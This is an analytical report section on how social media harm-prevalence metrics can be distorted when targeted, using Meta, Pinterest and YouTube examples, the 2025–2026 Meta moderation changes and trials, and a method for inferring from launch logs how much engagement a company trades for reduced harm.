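
### Whether users want the content

If people click on harmful posts and visit less often when they disappear, perhaps they want to see those posts, and the company should not decide otherwise. Some of the evidence supports this. Two of the five alternatives in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adding news and showing posts that challenge political stereotypes, made users' reported experiences slightly worse, so people can like a feed less even when researchers consider it healthier.

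Engagement is poor evidence of what people want. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found in a survey experiment that toxic content attracts engagement by arousing curiosity, and people can be curious about something they would rather not have seen. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) quotes this but disputes his description of the pattern as natural, because rankers that reward engagement also encourage creators to make such posts.

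Users don't always say they prefer the less harmful feed, either. Milli and colleagues found that the Twitter users they surveyed slightly preferred the ranked timeline despite its political tweets, and that it made them a little happier as well as angrier. These results support demoting particular kinds of posts more than replacing the whole ranker.

Letting users choose for themselves is a limited solution because few of them do. Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that only a few per cent of users touch any ranking control apart from following accounts. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends that platforms offer a choice of recommenders and set the default for minors to one that serves their long-term interests.

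A viewer's preferences also can't settle the question when someone else bears the harm. A person may sincerely enjoy posts that insult a minority, and members of that minority have no say in that person's settings.

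## How the metric goes wrong once it is a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the law named after him also applies to prevalence. A published prevalence figure is a fraction:

published prevalence = harmful views that labellers recognise / all views

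The fraction's numerator counts only content that breaks the current rules, in the parts of the platform that the company samples. The fraction falls when people see less harmful content, but it also falls when labellers miss more of it, when the rules become narrower, when harm moves somewhere the company doesn't sample, or when people see many more harmless posts. This can happen without dishonesty, since a team that tries fifty changes and keeps those that lower the figure will probably keep some that don't help users.

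### When the same classifier filters and measures

Suppose 100 of 10,000 views are harmful. A classifier gives 100 of the views a high score, and 60 of those are harmful. The company filters out everything with a high score, and the ranker fills the gaps with 100 low-scoring posts, 15 of which are harmful.

| Risk score | Views before | Harmful before | Views after | Harmful after | Surrogate's estimate after |
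|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 9,900 | 40 | 10,000 | 55 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 55 | 40 |

Harmful views fall by 45%, but a surrogate like Pinterest's shows a cut of about 60% because it still uses the earlier rate of harm among low-scoring views, about 0.40%.

The surrogate would be accurate if the replacements were ordinary low-scoring views. But the ranker selects posts that the same people are likely to respond to. Someone whose feed was full of posts that are now filtered may instead see similar posts, worded in ways the classifier doesn't detect.

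Pinterest's filtering test showed a gap of about this size. The reduction measured by direct labelling was 72% of the surrogate's reduction in one category and 65% in the other, compared with 75% in the example. The larger gap was in the category with the stricter filter, which removed items scoring 0.10 or more, while the other filter started at 0.70. The shared score may have caused the gaps, but this is only an inference. Xu and colleagues give no cause and consider the two methods to agree, and chance could also explain the difference.

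Pinterest regularly recalculates the harmful share of each bucket from a sample of the whole platform. In the example, this would correct the surrogate after a full launch, when the harmful share of low-scoring views would be 0.55%. Recalculating would hardly help during a test on 1% of users, because the replacement posts they see would be a tiny part of the sample.

The labels can have the same weakness if the model that labels the sample resembles the one that removes posts. Suppose both models recognise the same 700 of 1,000 harmful views, and the company prevents 600 of those 700. The measured number falls by 86%, from 700 to 100, while the true number falls by 60%, from 1,000 to 400. Auditing the surrogate against the labels can't reveal this, because labelling errors affect both the surrogate and the labels.

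A company can detect both problems by having labellers who have no part in enforcement check low-scoring views. If the harmful share of those views rises while the headline figure falls, the company is mostly removing content its classifier can already detect. Detecting a rise from 0.40% to 0.55% takes about 35,000 labels before the filter and about 35,000 after it. A few policy experts can't label that many views, so the company would need a larger team of reviewers or a separate model that experts have checked.

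### Dilution by harmless views

If a platform grows from one million to two million views a day and harmful views rise from 1,000 to 1,200, prevalence falls from 0.10% to 0.06%. A team could therefore meet a prevalence goal by autoplaying more harmless clips.

Dilution is easy to spot if the company publishes the number of harmful views next to the rate, since the number rises while the rate falls. The company should also publish the number of users. Suppose total views double and harmful views rise by 20%. If the number of users also doubles, the average user sees 40% fewer harmful items than before, but if the same people are scrolling twice as far, they see 20% more on average.

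Meta's figures for mistaken removals show how much the denominator matters. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram, and that about one in ten removals was a mistake. Both figures cover the same mistakes, but the first is a share of all content and the second is a share of removals. People produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content that quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. The first figure would also improve if people posted more and the number of mistakes stayed the same.

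### Narrower rules: Meta's changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta changed what its rules forbid and how actively it looks for violations. It dropped some restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender. FIRE, a US free-speech organisation that welcomed the change, quotes Meta's argument that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress.

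Meta also decided to focus its automated systems on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, it would rely more on user reports. It also took automated systems that made too many mistakes offline while it worked on them.

When a platform narrows its rules and also weakens enforcement, measured prevalence can stay about the same, because the first change lowers it and the second raises it. Suppose 500 of every million views break the old rules, and the new rules allow 150 of those. If weaker enforcement then increases views of every kind of harmful content by 40%, measured prevalence is 490 views per million, but about 700 per million would break the old rules.

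| | Views that break the old rules | Views that break the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 500 (0.050%) | 350 (0.035%) |
| After the changes | 700 (0.070%) | 490 (0.049%) |

The company publishes a prevalence of 0.050% before the changes and 0.049% after them, and reports that prevalence is stable, although harm has risen by 40% when measured under either set of rules.

These numbers are invented, and Meta has not published the real ones. After the first quarter of 2025, Meta reported that prevalence was largely unchanged in most areas. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and so did violent content. In its summaries for the first and third quarters, Meta did not report what prevalence would have been under the old rules. Meta said it made the changes to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes, but whatever the motive, the figures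 from before and after the changes are hard to compare.

Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineer, told Fortune (2025) that a post has done most of its harm by the time someone has reported it and Meta has reviewed it. Prevalence counts those early views, but it may not show a rise in them if Meta narrows its content rules at the same time.

Outsiders should be suspicious when removals fall sharply and prevalence doesn't change. According to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, Meta's automated removals fell from 35 million in the six months before its moderation changes to 17.2 million in the six months after.

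Fewer mistakes can explain only part of this drop. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. If that rate applied to the 35 million, between 3.5 and 7 million were mistakes, but removals fell by almost 18 million. The rest of the drop must have come from narrower rules, from people posting fewer violations, or from violating posts that Meta left up or removed only after a report.

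### Harm that moves out of the measured area

People who post insults for attention can reword them to just comply with the rules. The ranker can have a similar effect without anyone intending it, because when it can't show a violating post it shows the next most engaging one, which may be borderline. Suppose views of violating content fall from 1,000 to 600 while views of borderline content rise from 3,000 to 3,700. Published prevalence falls by 40%, but combined views rise by 300. Users are worse off if they find both kinds equally harmful, as they did in Facebook's 2018 research.

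An early sign that the metric is going wrong is a growing share of views just below the score at which the company acts. Pinterest's surrogate already uses the share of views in each score bucket, so Pinterest could check for this without new labels. It would still need to label some of those views, using a fixed definition of borderline content, to find out whether they are harmful.

Harm can also move from feeds to places the metric doesn't cover, such as comments and private messages. A rise in user reports from those places is a reason to look more closely. The company can label a small sample of comments every few months, even if the sample is too small to give a precise figure. For private messages, it will usually have to ask users about their experiences, since sampling conversations would invade their privacy.

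Differences between languages can hide harm even when the company samples every language. Suppose the company moves reviewers and engineers to its main language. Harm there halves, but it doubles in a second language, where labellers catch only 30% of harmful views. For simplicity, the table assumes no false positives.

| | Share of views | Sensitivity | True prevalence | Measured prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
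| Main language | 80% | 90% | 0.10% → 0.05% | 0.090% → 0.045% |
| Second language | 20% | 30% | 0.10% → 0.20% | 0.030% → 0.060% |
| Whole platform | 100% | | 0.10% → 0.08% | 0.078% → 0.048% |

Measured prevalence falls by 38%, almost twice the true fall of 20%. Even after harm in the second language doubles, its measured prevalence is not much higher than the main language's. To prevent this distortion, the company has to test its labellers separately in each language and correct each language's figure before combining them. A goal that requires improvement in the worst-affected language would also discourage the company from neglecting that language.

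### Lawful posts removed by mistake

A prevalence goal rewards a team for preventing views of harmful posts but doesn't penalise it for removing harmless ones. Suppose a classifier with a high threshold removes 600 harmful posts and 30 harmless ones. With a lower threshold, it removes 900 harmful posts and 600 harmless ones. Prevalence falls, but the company removes 570 more harmless posts to catch 300 more harmful ones.

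In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in ten of those removals were mistakes. The estimate excluded large spam attacks. These figures show how common mistaken removals can be, but they don't show that a prevalence goal caused them. By the second quarter of 2025, Meta had cut its mistakes in the US by more than 75%.

Meta now also publishes its enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, it was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. In the latest report, for the first half of 2026, Meta puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

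Precision is a good guardrail for prevalence but would be a poor goal by itself. In the example above, precision is 95% with the high threshold and 60% with the lower one, so a company can raise precision by removing only the most obvious violations. Publishing both prevalence and precision makes it harder to improve one by worsening the other.

But even together, the two measures leave gaps. Precision doesn't cover posts that the company demotes, and it gives a post that ten people would have seen the same weight as one that a million would have seen. It also counts a removal as correct whenever the post broke the rules, so it can't show that a rule forbids too much.

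Appeals give some warning of excessive removal, but their number also falls when a company removes less. In early 2025, for example, Meta reported fewer removals, appeals and restored posts. A better check is for experts to review a random sample of removed and demoted posts, including those whose authors never appealed.

### An outside count of threats on Facebook

In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a count of abusive comments on Facebook that seemed to contradict Meta's stable figures. The organisation campaigns on the issue, and its open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, *Meta must stop enabling violent threats & abuse*, calls on Meta to restore proactive enforcement.

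WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* describes a study of the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the US House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers. The researchers collected nearly eight million comments on these politicians' posts from the six months before and the six months after Meta's changes. They used AI models to identify comments that probably broke Meta's current rules on violence, hateful conduct, or bullying and harassment. Applying the current rules to both periods was a good choice, because it means the difference can't come from judging the two periods by different rules.

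The published findings are comment counts. Ynet reports that the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so we can calculate rates.

| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Change in number | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | ×4.2 | 8 | 14 | ×1.7 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | ×4.3 | 31 | 54 | ×1.7 |
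| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | ×2.5 | 71 | 71 | ×1.0 |

The number of threats quadrupled, but the rate per comment rose by only about two thirds. Harassment grew no faster than comments overall. The counts still matter to the politicians, who received four times as many threats regardless of how many friendly comments came with them. The rates are more useful for judging whether the conversation became more abusive or simply larger.

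The growth in comments has several possible causes. Meta had begun to recommend more political content, and a new president took office in the same month. A smaller study by the ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, collected 337,763 comments from the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress in early 2025. The Jerusalem Post reports that both hateful and non-hateful comments increased on those pages from 4 February.

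Errors in the AI labels also weaken the count. Ynet reports that manual checks found the labels about 79% accurate. This is probably the share of flagged comments that people confirmed, because a 21% error rate across all the comments would mean about 1.6 million mistakes, far more than the roughly 100,000 comments that the models flagged. If the share was the same in both periods, the errors would not affect the changes in the table.

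The researchers were also able to collect only comments that were still online. If they collected the comments from both periods at the same time, Meta and the commenters would have had more time to delete the older ones, which would exaggerate the rise.

The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison platform. In *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* (Christopher), the same organisation reports that threats and wishes of harm against ten candidates on X increased fivefold before the November 2026 elections. X had cut its moderation years earlier, so political events may be able to cause a large rise without a new policy change. Similar counts from X for the months around January 2025 would have helped separate the effect of Meta's changes from the effect of the news.

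According to The Star's *Watchdog*, Meta's spokesman replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. He said the company couldn't address the report's claims because it had not received the report before publication. WIRED had sent Meta the abusive comments that the report cited, but Meta did not comment on them. Many of them disappeared from Facebook hours before the report came out.

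Meta's reply is compatible with the count. Its prevalence figure covers all kinds of content worldwide and may leave out comments. Even if it included them, the rise would be too small to notice. If a platform has ten billion views a day and 1,000 people read each hateful comment, the 23,100 additional hateful comments would make up about 0.001% of views over six months, while Meta publishes prevalence to the nearest 0.01%.

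The reply also covers only hateful conduct, not threats or harassment. Because Meta had relaxed its rules in this area, among others, prevalence under the new rules could stay stable even if people saw more of what the old rules prohibited.

The count is fairly good evidence that threats and hate became more common in comments to prominent members of Congress. It is much weaker evidence of how much Meta's changes contributed to this, and it can't show whether Facebook users as a whole saw more abuse.

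### Splitting a change into its causes

A company can prevent many of these problems by setting up a few routines before it makes prevalence a target. The people who label the sample should not report to the team that has to lower prevalence, and they should not see the risk scores. If a language model does the labelling, the company should use a different model for enforcement and have people check part of the sample.

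When the rules or the labellers change, the company can relabel old samples only if it has kept copies of the posts and of the rules that applied at the time. It needs the copies because a sample of what is still online would lack much of the worst content. Privacy law may limit how long the company can keep the posts, so it should relabel soon after each change.

Suppose published prevalence falls from 0.100% in January to 0.080% in June. Between those months, the company narrowed its rules, retrained its labellers and launched a new ranker, while keeping a holdout group of users on the old one. The company can split the fall into four parts.

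| Sample | Rules | Labellers | Ranker | Prevalence | Cause of the difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Old | Old | Old | 0.100% | |
| January | New | Old | Old | 0.070% | Rules: −0.030 points |
| January | New | New | Old | 0.085% | Labelling: +0.015 |
| June, holdout | New | New | Old | 0.095% | Content mix: +0.010 |
| June, other users | New | New | New | 0.080% | Ranking: −0.015 |

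The published fall in prevalence is 20%, but with the rules and labelling held constant it is only about 6%, from 0.085% to 0.080%. The new ranker cut prevalence by 16% compared with the holdout, but a worsening content mix offset part of that. "Content mix" includes everything that changed for both groups, such as what people posted and how much of it the company removed. Separating the effects of those two would need another experiment.

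The order of the steps can affect the size of each effect. Suppose the company had first relabelled the January sample with the new labellers under the old rules and got 0.125%. The labelling effect would then be +0.025 points instead of +0.015, and the rules effect −0.040 instead of −0.030. Their combined effect is −0.015 either way. The company can average the estimates from the two orders, which gives +0.020 for labelling and −0.035 for rules, and should publish the method it used.

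The last two steps need the most labels. Relabelling the same posts removes much of the random sampling error, but the January sample, the June holdout and the other June users are separate samples. With 10,000 labels in each, even with the best split between high-risk and low-risk views, the margin of error for a difference would be about ±0.035 points, more than twice the effect of the ranker. Reducing it to ±0.005 would take about 500,000 labels per sample. Pinterest labels around a million items a day for its measurement, so a large platform that uses language models could label this many a few times a year.

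## Showing from a company's decisions that less harm is a goal

A company can guard its harm metric against all these distortions and still choose its ranker for engagement alone. It shows more convincingly that less harm is a goal when it gives something up to reduce harm. A change that reduces harm without losing engagement is poor evidence, because most companies would accept less harm if they lost nothing by it.

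### Evidence from weak to strong

| Evidence | What it costs the company | How it could exist without the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Almost nothing | The company wants a good reputation |
| Safety features | Development time, but little engagement if few people use them | Users have to find the features and switch them on |
| A published harm metric | The cost of measuring, and criticism if the figure rises | Nobody looks at the figure when choosing a ranker |
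| A harm metric in team goals and pay | Staff time and bonuses | Only the safety team has the goal |
| Launches blocked because of harm | Engagement the company could have gained | The team expects to fix the change and launch it later |
| Engagement knowingly sacrificed | Engagement the company already had | A court or advertisers demanded it |

A company can easily say that it wants to reduce harm, so its statements don't settle whether that is one of its goals. When a group of US states took Meta to trial in August 2026, their lawyer told the jury that the company had put profits ahead of safety, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*.

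Safety features are better evidence that less harm is a goal if they apply by default. Fortune (2026) distinguishes a tool that a teenager or parent has to find and turn on from a limit built into the product. In Meta's 2021 document, 0.72% of people had like counts hidden when they had to opt in, compared with 35% when hiding was the default. If hiding like counts made a person use the app 1% less, the opt-in version would reduce total use by 0.007% and the default version by 0.35%.

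A published metric exposes a company to criticism, but the company chooses which metric to publish. In the states' trial, Arturo Bejar testified that Meta had surveyed how often users experienced harmful content, but published estimates of rule violations instead. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reports that he called the result "a false impression of safety". Prevalence has uses that surveys can't serve, so publishing it isn't deceptive in itself. But a company that has both measures and publishes only the more flattering one risks very little criticism by publishing it.

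Putting a harm metric in a team's goals affects what its members work on and who gets promoted. The metric is much stronger evidence that a company is trying to reduce harm if it is in the ranking team's goals as well as the safety team's. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and a safety team's goal doesn't change that.

A bonus formula can set how much engagement a team should be willing to lose to reduce harm. Suppose a ranking team earns 10 points for each 1% of extra engagement and 0.2 points for each 1% cut in prevalence. The team then gains from a change that cuts prevalence by 1% only if the change lowers engagement by less than 0.02%.

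A guardrail that has never blocked a launch is little evidence that less harm is a goal. If it does block one, the team may fix the ranker and launch it a month later, in which case the company loses only a month of extra engagement. A lasting loss of engagement is stronger evidence, provided the company expected the loss and accepted it voluntarily.

### Inferring an exchange rate from launches

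A launch log records which tested changes a company launched and which it rejected. An outsider with access to the log can estimate how much engagement the company will give up to reduce harm.

Let w be the percentage of engagement that the company would give up to cut prevalence by 1%. If it considers nothing else, it launches a change when

change in engagement − w × change in prevalence > 0

with both changes in per cent. This w does the same job as the λ in a ranking penalty, but we infer it from decisions.

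Suppose the company launches a ranker that raises engagement by 0.3% and prevalence by 2%. The gain must have been worth at least as much to the company as the extra harm, so w is at most 0.3 / 2 = 0.15. It then launches a change that lowers engagement by 0.1% and prevalence by 5%, so w is at least 0.1 / 5 = 0.02. Later it rejects a change that would have lowered engagement by 0.2% and prevalence by 4%, so w is at most 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. The table adds two more decisions.

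| Decision | Engagement | Prevalence | What it implies about w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | +0.3% | +2% | At most 0.15 |
| Launched | −0.1% | −5% | At least 0.02 |
| Rejected | −0.2% | −4% | At most 0.05 |
| Rejected | +0.1% | +4% | At least 0.025 |
| Launched | +0.2% | −3% | Nothing |

Together, these decisions imply that w is between 0.025 and 0.05. The last launch improved both quantities, so a company that cared nothing about harm would have made it too. A company could fill a safety report with such launches without showing that less harm is one of its goals.

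If the platform has a billion views a day and a prevalence of 0.10%, cutting prevalence by 1% avoids about 10,000 harmful views a day. If engagement is proportional to views, the range means the company would give up 250,000 to 500,000 views to avoid them, or 25 to 50 ordinary views for each harmful one.

The number of ordinary views a company would give up to avoid one harmful view depends on prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the same w would mean giving up 250 to 500. Comparing two companies by w alone would therefore be unfair to the one with less harm, so it is better to compare how many ordinary views each would give up.

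Sometimes no value of w fits every decision. If the company also launched a change that raised engagement by 0.02% and prevalence by 2%, w would have to be at most 0.01, which contradicts the lower limit of 0.025. Perhaps two teams apply different standards, or the company changed its policy between the decisions. With several hundred decisions, an auditor can model how the chance of a launch depends on its effects on engagement and prevalence, and estimate an average exchange rate between the two for each team or year.

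### What can distort the estimate

Prevalence changes measured in a single test are often too noisy to take at face value. Suppose the margin of error is ±5% and rankers' true effects on prevalence vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1%. A measured rise of 2% then points to a true rise of only about 0.27%, because most of the measured change is probably chance. If the managers allowed for this, their launch of the first ranker in the table shows only that w is at most 1.1, rather than at most 0.15.

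If engagement is measured precisely, the same correction applies to every row, and the range for w becomes roughly 0.19 to 0.38, more than seven times the original estimate. A company with a poor harm metric can therefore look more indifferent to harm than it is. An auditor needs to know what the test measured and what the managers believed about each change when they decided.

Managers may also have had other reasons for a decision. Guy Rosen, for example, gave fairness to publishers as a reason for limiting Facebook's "hate bait" model, but in a log with only engagement and prevalence, that decision would look like a low value of w. The log could also lead to an overestimate of w, since a company may accept a loss because it expects advertisers to pay more or users to return more often later.

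Competition also affects these decisions. A company might accept a 1% loss of engagement if its rivals made the same change, but refuse if its users would move to another app. An outsider who saw the refusal in the company's log would infer an exchange rate that applies only when the company acts alone.

The hardest problem is accounting for experiments that nobody ran. If engineers know that managers reject any safety change that reduces engagement, they will stop proposing such changes. The experiment log would then contain only safety improvements that did not reduce engagement, and the company could truthfully say that it had launched every safety change its staff tested. An auditor would have to look at abandoned proposals and ask the engineers what they had decided not to build.

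### Facebook's ranking decisions

Facebook's records describe several such decisions but usually leave out the numbers. In the "bad for the world" experiments, the weaker demotion that Facebook approved didn't reduce visits, so the approval sets no lower limit on w. Facebook rejected the strong version, which did reduce visits. That decision sets an upper limit on w, but we can't calculate it without the effect sizes.

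An invented example shows how much the missing figures matter. Suppose the strong demotion cut views of objectionable content by 10% and visits by 0.2%. If managers rejected it in favour of no change, w would be at most 0.02. But if they already expected a weaker version to cut those views by 6% without reducing visits, they were refusing to lose 0.2% of visits for only the remaining 4 percentage points, and the upper limit would be 0.05. If visits had fallen by 2% instead of 0.2%, both limits would be ten times as high.

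The staff memo on reshared posts is more revealing because it recorded a rule that Facebook would not extend the change to other topics if that meant a "material tradeoff" with engagement. Taken literally, the rule allows only negligible losses of engagement, however large the reduction in harm, which puts the exchange rate for those topics close to zero. The rate may have been higher for civic and health content, where Facebook had already made the change.

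### Internal documents from the 2026 trials

In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta in cases about harm to young users. The Los Angeles jury decided that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a woman, now 20, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused a new trial, and both companies appealed in July.

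That case was mainly about design features such as autoplay. YouTube argued that it isn't a social media platform, and both companies questioned whether the case intruded on their legal protection for content posted by others. The jury did not have to decide how much engagement either company would have given up to reduce harm, so the verdict is only indirect evidence about their goals.

The New Mexico case produced a more detailed public record. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. In August, a judge ruled that Meta's platforms had contributed to a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites these internal Meta documents,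 among others.

| Date | What the document recorded |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers |
| May 2020 | Fewer notifications lead to fewer sessions and less time spent |
| October 2020 | An employee attributed 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors to "People You May Know" |
| August 2022 | 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a week showed behaviour associated with problematic use |
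| June 2023 | Teenagers had worse "integrity experiences" than adults, and engagement terms especially drove their ranking |

The 2023 presentation bears most directly on ranking. Meta's researchers had found more harm among teenagers and knew that engagement had an especially large influence on what teenagers saw. This is good evidence of what some people at the company knew, but it doesn't show that anyone tested a safer ranker for teenagers and rejected it, so we can't calculate an exchange rate from it.

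Narayanan, an expert witness on recommendation algorithms, testified that Meta could give safety and well-being more weight in what it optimises. He also said it could measure long-term value, but that it commonly ran short-term experiments. If Meta's usual tests were short, they would have missed harm that builds up slowly, whether or not its managers wanted to reduce it.

The judge also found that Meta's prevalence reports did not give users adequate information about the risks to young people. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert on reducing such harms, testified that the reports measure how well Meta detects problems, not how common the problems are. His claim is too strong for the prevalence figures, because reviewers label samples that include posts Meta's systems missed. But the figures leave out harm that the rules allow or that reviewers don't recognise.

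TechDaily's *Meta Loses Two Landmark Cases, Paving the Way for More Lawsuits* reports two other emails about what teams were trying to achieve. In January 2021 Max Eulenstein, a Meta vice-president, wrote that nobody wakes up wanting to open Instagram as many times as possible that day, but that product teams were aiming for exactly this. In the other email, an employee joked about optimising for a glance at a phone in chemistry class. Eulenstein's email is much better evidence because he was a senior manager describing how teams worked, though neither email shows what the teams' goals are now.

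Lawyers choose the most damaging documents to present at trial, so those documents may not be typical. The surviving documents may also be incomplete. A judge in Washington, DC, found that Meta's lawyers had advised staff to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of studies on teenagers' mental health to reduce the company's legal liability. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* also quotes Meta's reply that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

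Meta rejects the broader conclusion. It told the Associated Press that it was confident in its record of protecting teenagers and that the claims misrepresented the facts. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) also reports that Meta will appeal, and mentions Instagram's Teen Accounts, which limit who can contact teenagers and what content they see. The judge credited Meta with significant improvements in protecting adolescents during the case. The timing of these improvements suggests that the lawsuit helped, although better technology may have played a part.

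### Changes that cost engagement

Facebook and YouTube have both sometimes accepted a drop in the time people spend on them. Facebook did so knowingly when it moved to "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, but it wanted more comments in return, so it was trading one kind of engagement for another. YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos is better evidence that a company will tolerate a loss for a while, since YouTube kept the test running while watch time was down. Watch time later recovered, so we can't tell whether YouTube would have accepted a permanent loss.

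During the New Mexico case, Meta proposed limits on notifications to teenagers. Such limits reduce the time people spend, by the reasoning in Meta's own 2020 presentation. The judge found the proposals compelling and barred most notifications to users under 18 at night and during school hours. Meta thus offered a change that its staff expected to reduce engagement, but it did so while facing a court order that could have reduced engagement more.

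A settlement in August 2026 went further, and ended the states' trial against Meta, in which the head of Instagram had begun to defend the company's record. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes a general limit of two hours a day for teenagers across Facebook and Instagram combined, with no access from midnight to 6 am. A federal judge has approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

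With the daily limit, Meta loses no usage from a teenager who spends 40 minutes a day on its apps, but it loses a lot from the heaviest users. In New Mexico, the top 1% of teenagers on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day on it. A limit of 120 minutes would cut their use by about 59% or more if they didn't get around it.

This is a real sacrifice of engagement, but Meta made it to end a lawsuit, so it is weak evidence that Meta would have chosen less harm on its own. Meta also wants its rivals to accept similar limits. IAPP reports that about $5.3 billion of the settlement depends on YouTube and TikTok each adopting measures that include a one-hour daily limit and making a matching payment. Meta may want this because the measures work better across all platforms, because it would otherwise lose teenagers to competitors, or for both reasons.

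Protections that Meta adopted without being required to would be better evidence. The New Mexico order covers only that state and lasts five years. If Meta applied the same protections in countries that don't require them, or kept them after the order expired, it would be giving up engagement voluntarily.

### Making the evidence routine

Companies should disclose how they make these decisions, so that outsiders don't need a lawsuit to find out. The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes that platforms publish their recommenders' input data and weights, and the metrics they use to judge the teams that design the recommenders. The team metrics may be more informative than the weights. X's published weights include a large penalty for predicted reports, but they don't show whether X would reject a ranker that raised both engagement and harm. Companies should also publish how much each metric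 counts towards bonuses, so that readers can work out how much extra harm would cancel out a given gain in engagement.

The institute also wants platforms to run holdouts of at least 12 months continuously, publish the results and have an independent party audit them. The results would show how a year of launches affected users, but they would be poor evidence of the company's exchange rate. Suppose engagement rises by 4% over the year and prevalence by 6%. If the company had accepted all the year's changes as one package, w could be as high as 0.67. But one of those launches, identifiable only from the launch log, might have raised engagement by 0.05% and prevalence by 5%, which would put w at no more than 0.01.

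Thresholds are more useful if the company fixes them before it sees the results. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms, partly because the state's requests were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". It refused to appoint a safety monitor for a similar reason. The judge compared Meta to a polluting factory and objected that the monitor would have decided which pollutants to test for and how much of each was acceptable.

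The judge did set one numerical target. Meta must report its current rate of detecting new child sexual abuse material and improve that rate by at least 5% by the end of the five years. The order doesn't specify whether a rate of 60% would have to reach 63% or 65%, or how Meta should estimate the material it missed. The states' settlement also sets a target, which Techopedia reports is to respond within six hours to 90% of certain reports from teenagers about potentially harmful content. This is easy to check, but response time doesn't measure how many people had already seen the content.

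A threshold for a recommender could be just as specific. A company could commit to launching a ranker only if a test rules out a rise in harmful views of more than 2%. It could also commit to reversing changes if its holdout shows a rise of more than 1% over a year. It would first have to make its tests precise enough, or the rule would block many harmless changes. A manager could approve an exception, but would have to sign it and record the reason.

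Such a rule would answer the judge's complaint about vagueness, but not his other objections. He also found that the state's requests would interfere unreasonably with Meta's business and would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. In the US, it may therefore be easier for companies to adopt launch thresholds voluntarily or in a settlement than for courts to impose them.

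A launch log that auditors can inspect would need more than test results.

| Entry | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Effects the team predicted before the test | To see whether managers knowingly accepted a loss |
| Measured changes in engagement and harmful views, with margins of error | To allow for chance |
| Reasons for the decision, including legal and commercial ones | To separate concern about harm from other motives |
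| Alternatives, and proposals that never reached a test | To find safety changes that staff abandoned early |
| The manager who decided | To compare standards across teams |

The team should log each experiment before it starts, so that nobody can leave out a test with an awkward result. Auditors could compare the log with the experiment system's own records. The settlement gives its auditor unusually broad access. According to Tech Policy Press, Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices must agree on the auditor, who can use Meta's staff, systems and raw data. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) adds that the auditor may communicate with the attorneys general.

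Testing extremely harmful rankers and then rejecting them would do little to raise a company's apparent exchange rate. Rejecting a ranker that raises engagement by 0.1% and prevalence by 20% shows only that the company's exchange rate w is at least 0.005. To show a high exchange rate, the company has to turn down a lot of engagement for a small reduction in harm, unless it falsifies the measurements.

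Written records also create a legal risk. Much of the evidence against Meta came from its own research, so another company might decide it is safer not to study harm at all. Voluntary disclosure would then put companies that look for problems at a disadvantage. Requiring every large platform to run the same tests and keep the same log would reduce that disadvantage.

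## Checking the claim from outside: audits and regulators

A company writes its own launch log and calculates its own harm metric, so outsiders need a way to check both. Google and Meta have each paid for a review of their published figures. Regulators in the EU and the UK can investigate further because they have legal powers to demand internal data and fine companies that break the rules.

### Reviews that companies commissioned

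Barnett's 2021 review of YouTube's violative view rate, which Google paid for, covered the sampling method but not the data, the code or the quality of the labels. Barnett therefore couldn't confirm that the company followed its own method. If YouTube's reviewers missed 40% of violations and made no other mistakes, a published rate of 0.10% would correspond to a true rate of about 0.17%, even with a sound sampling method.

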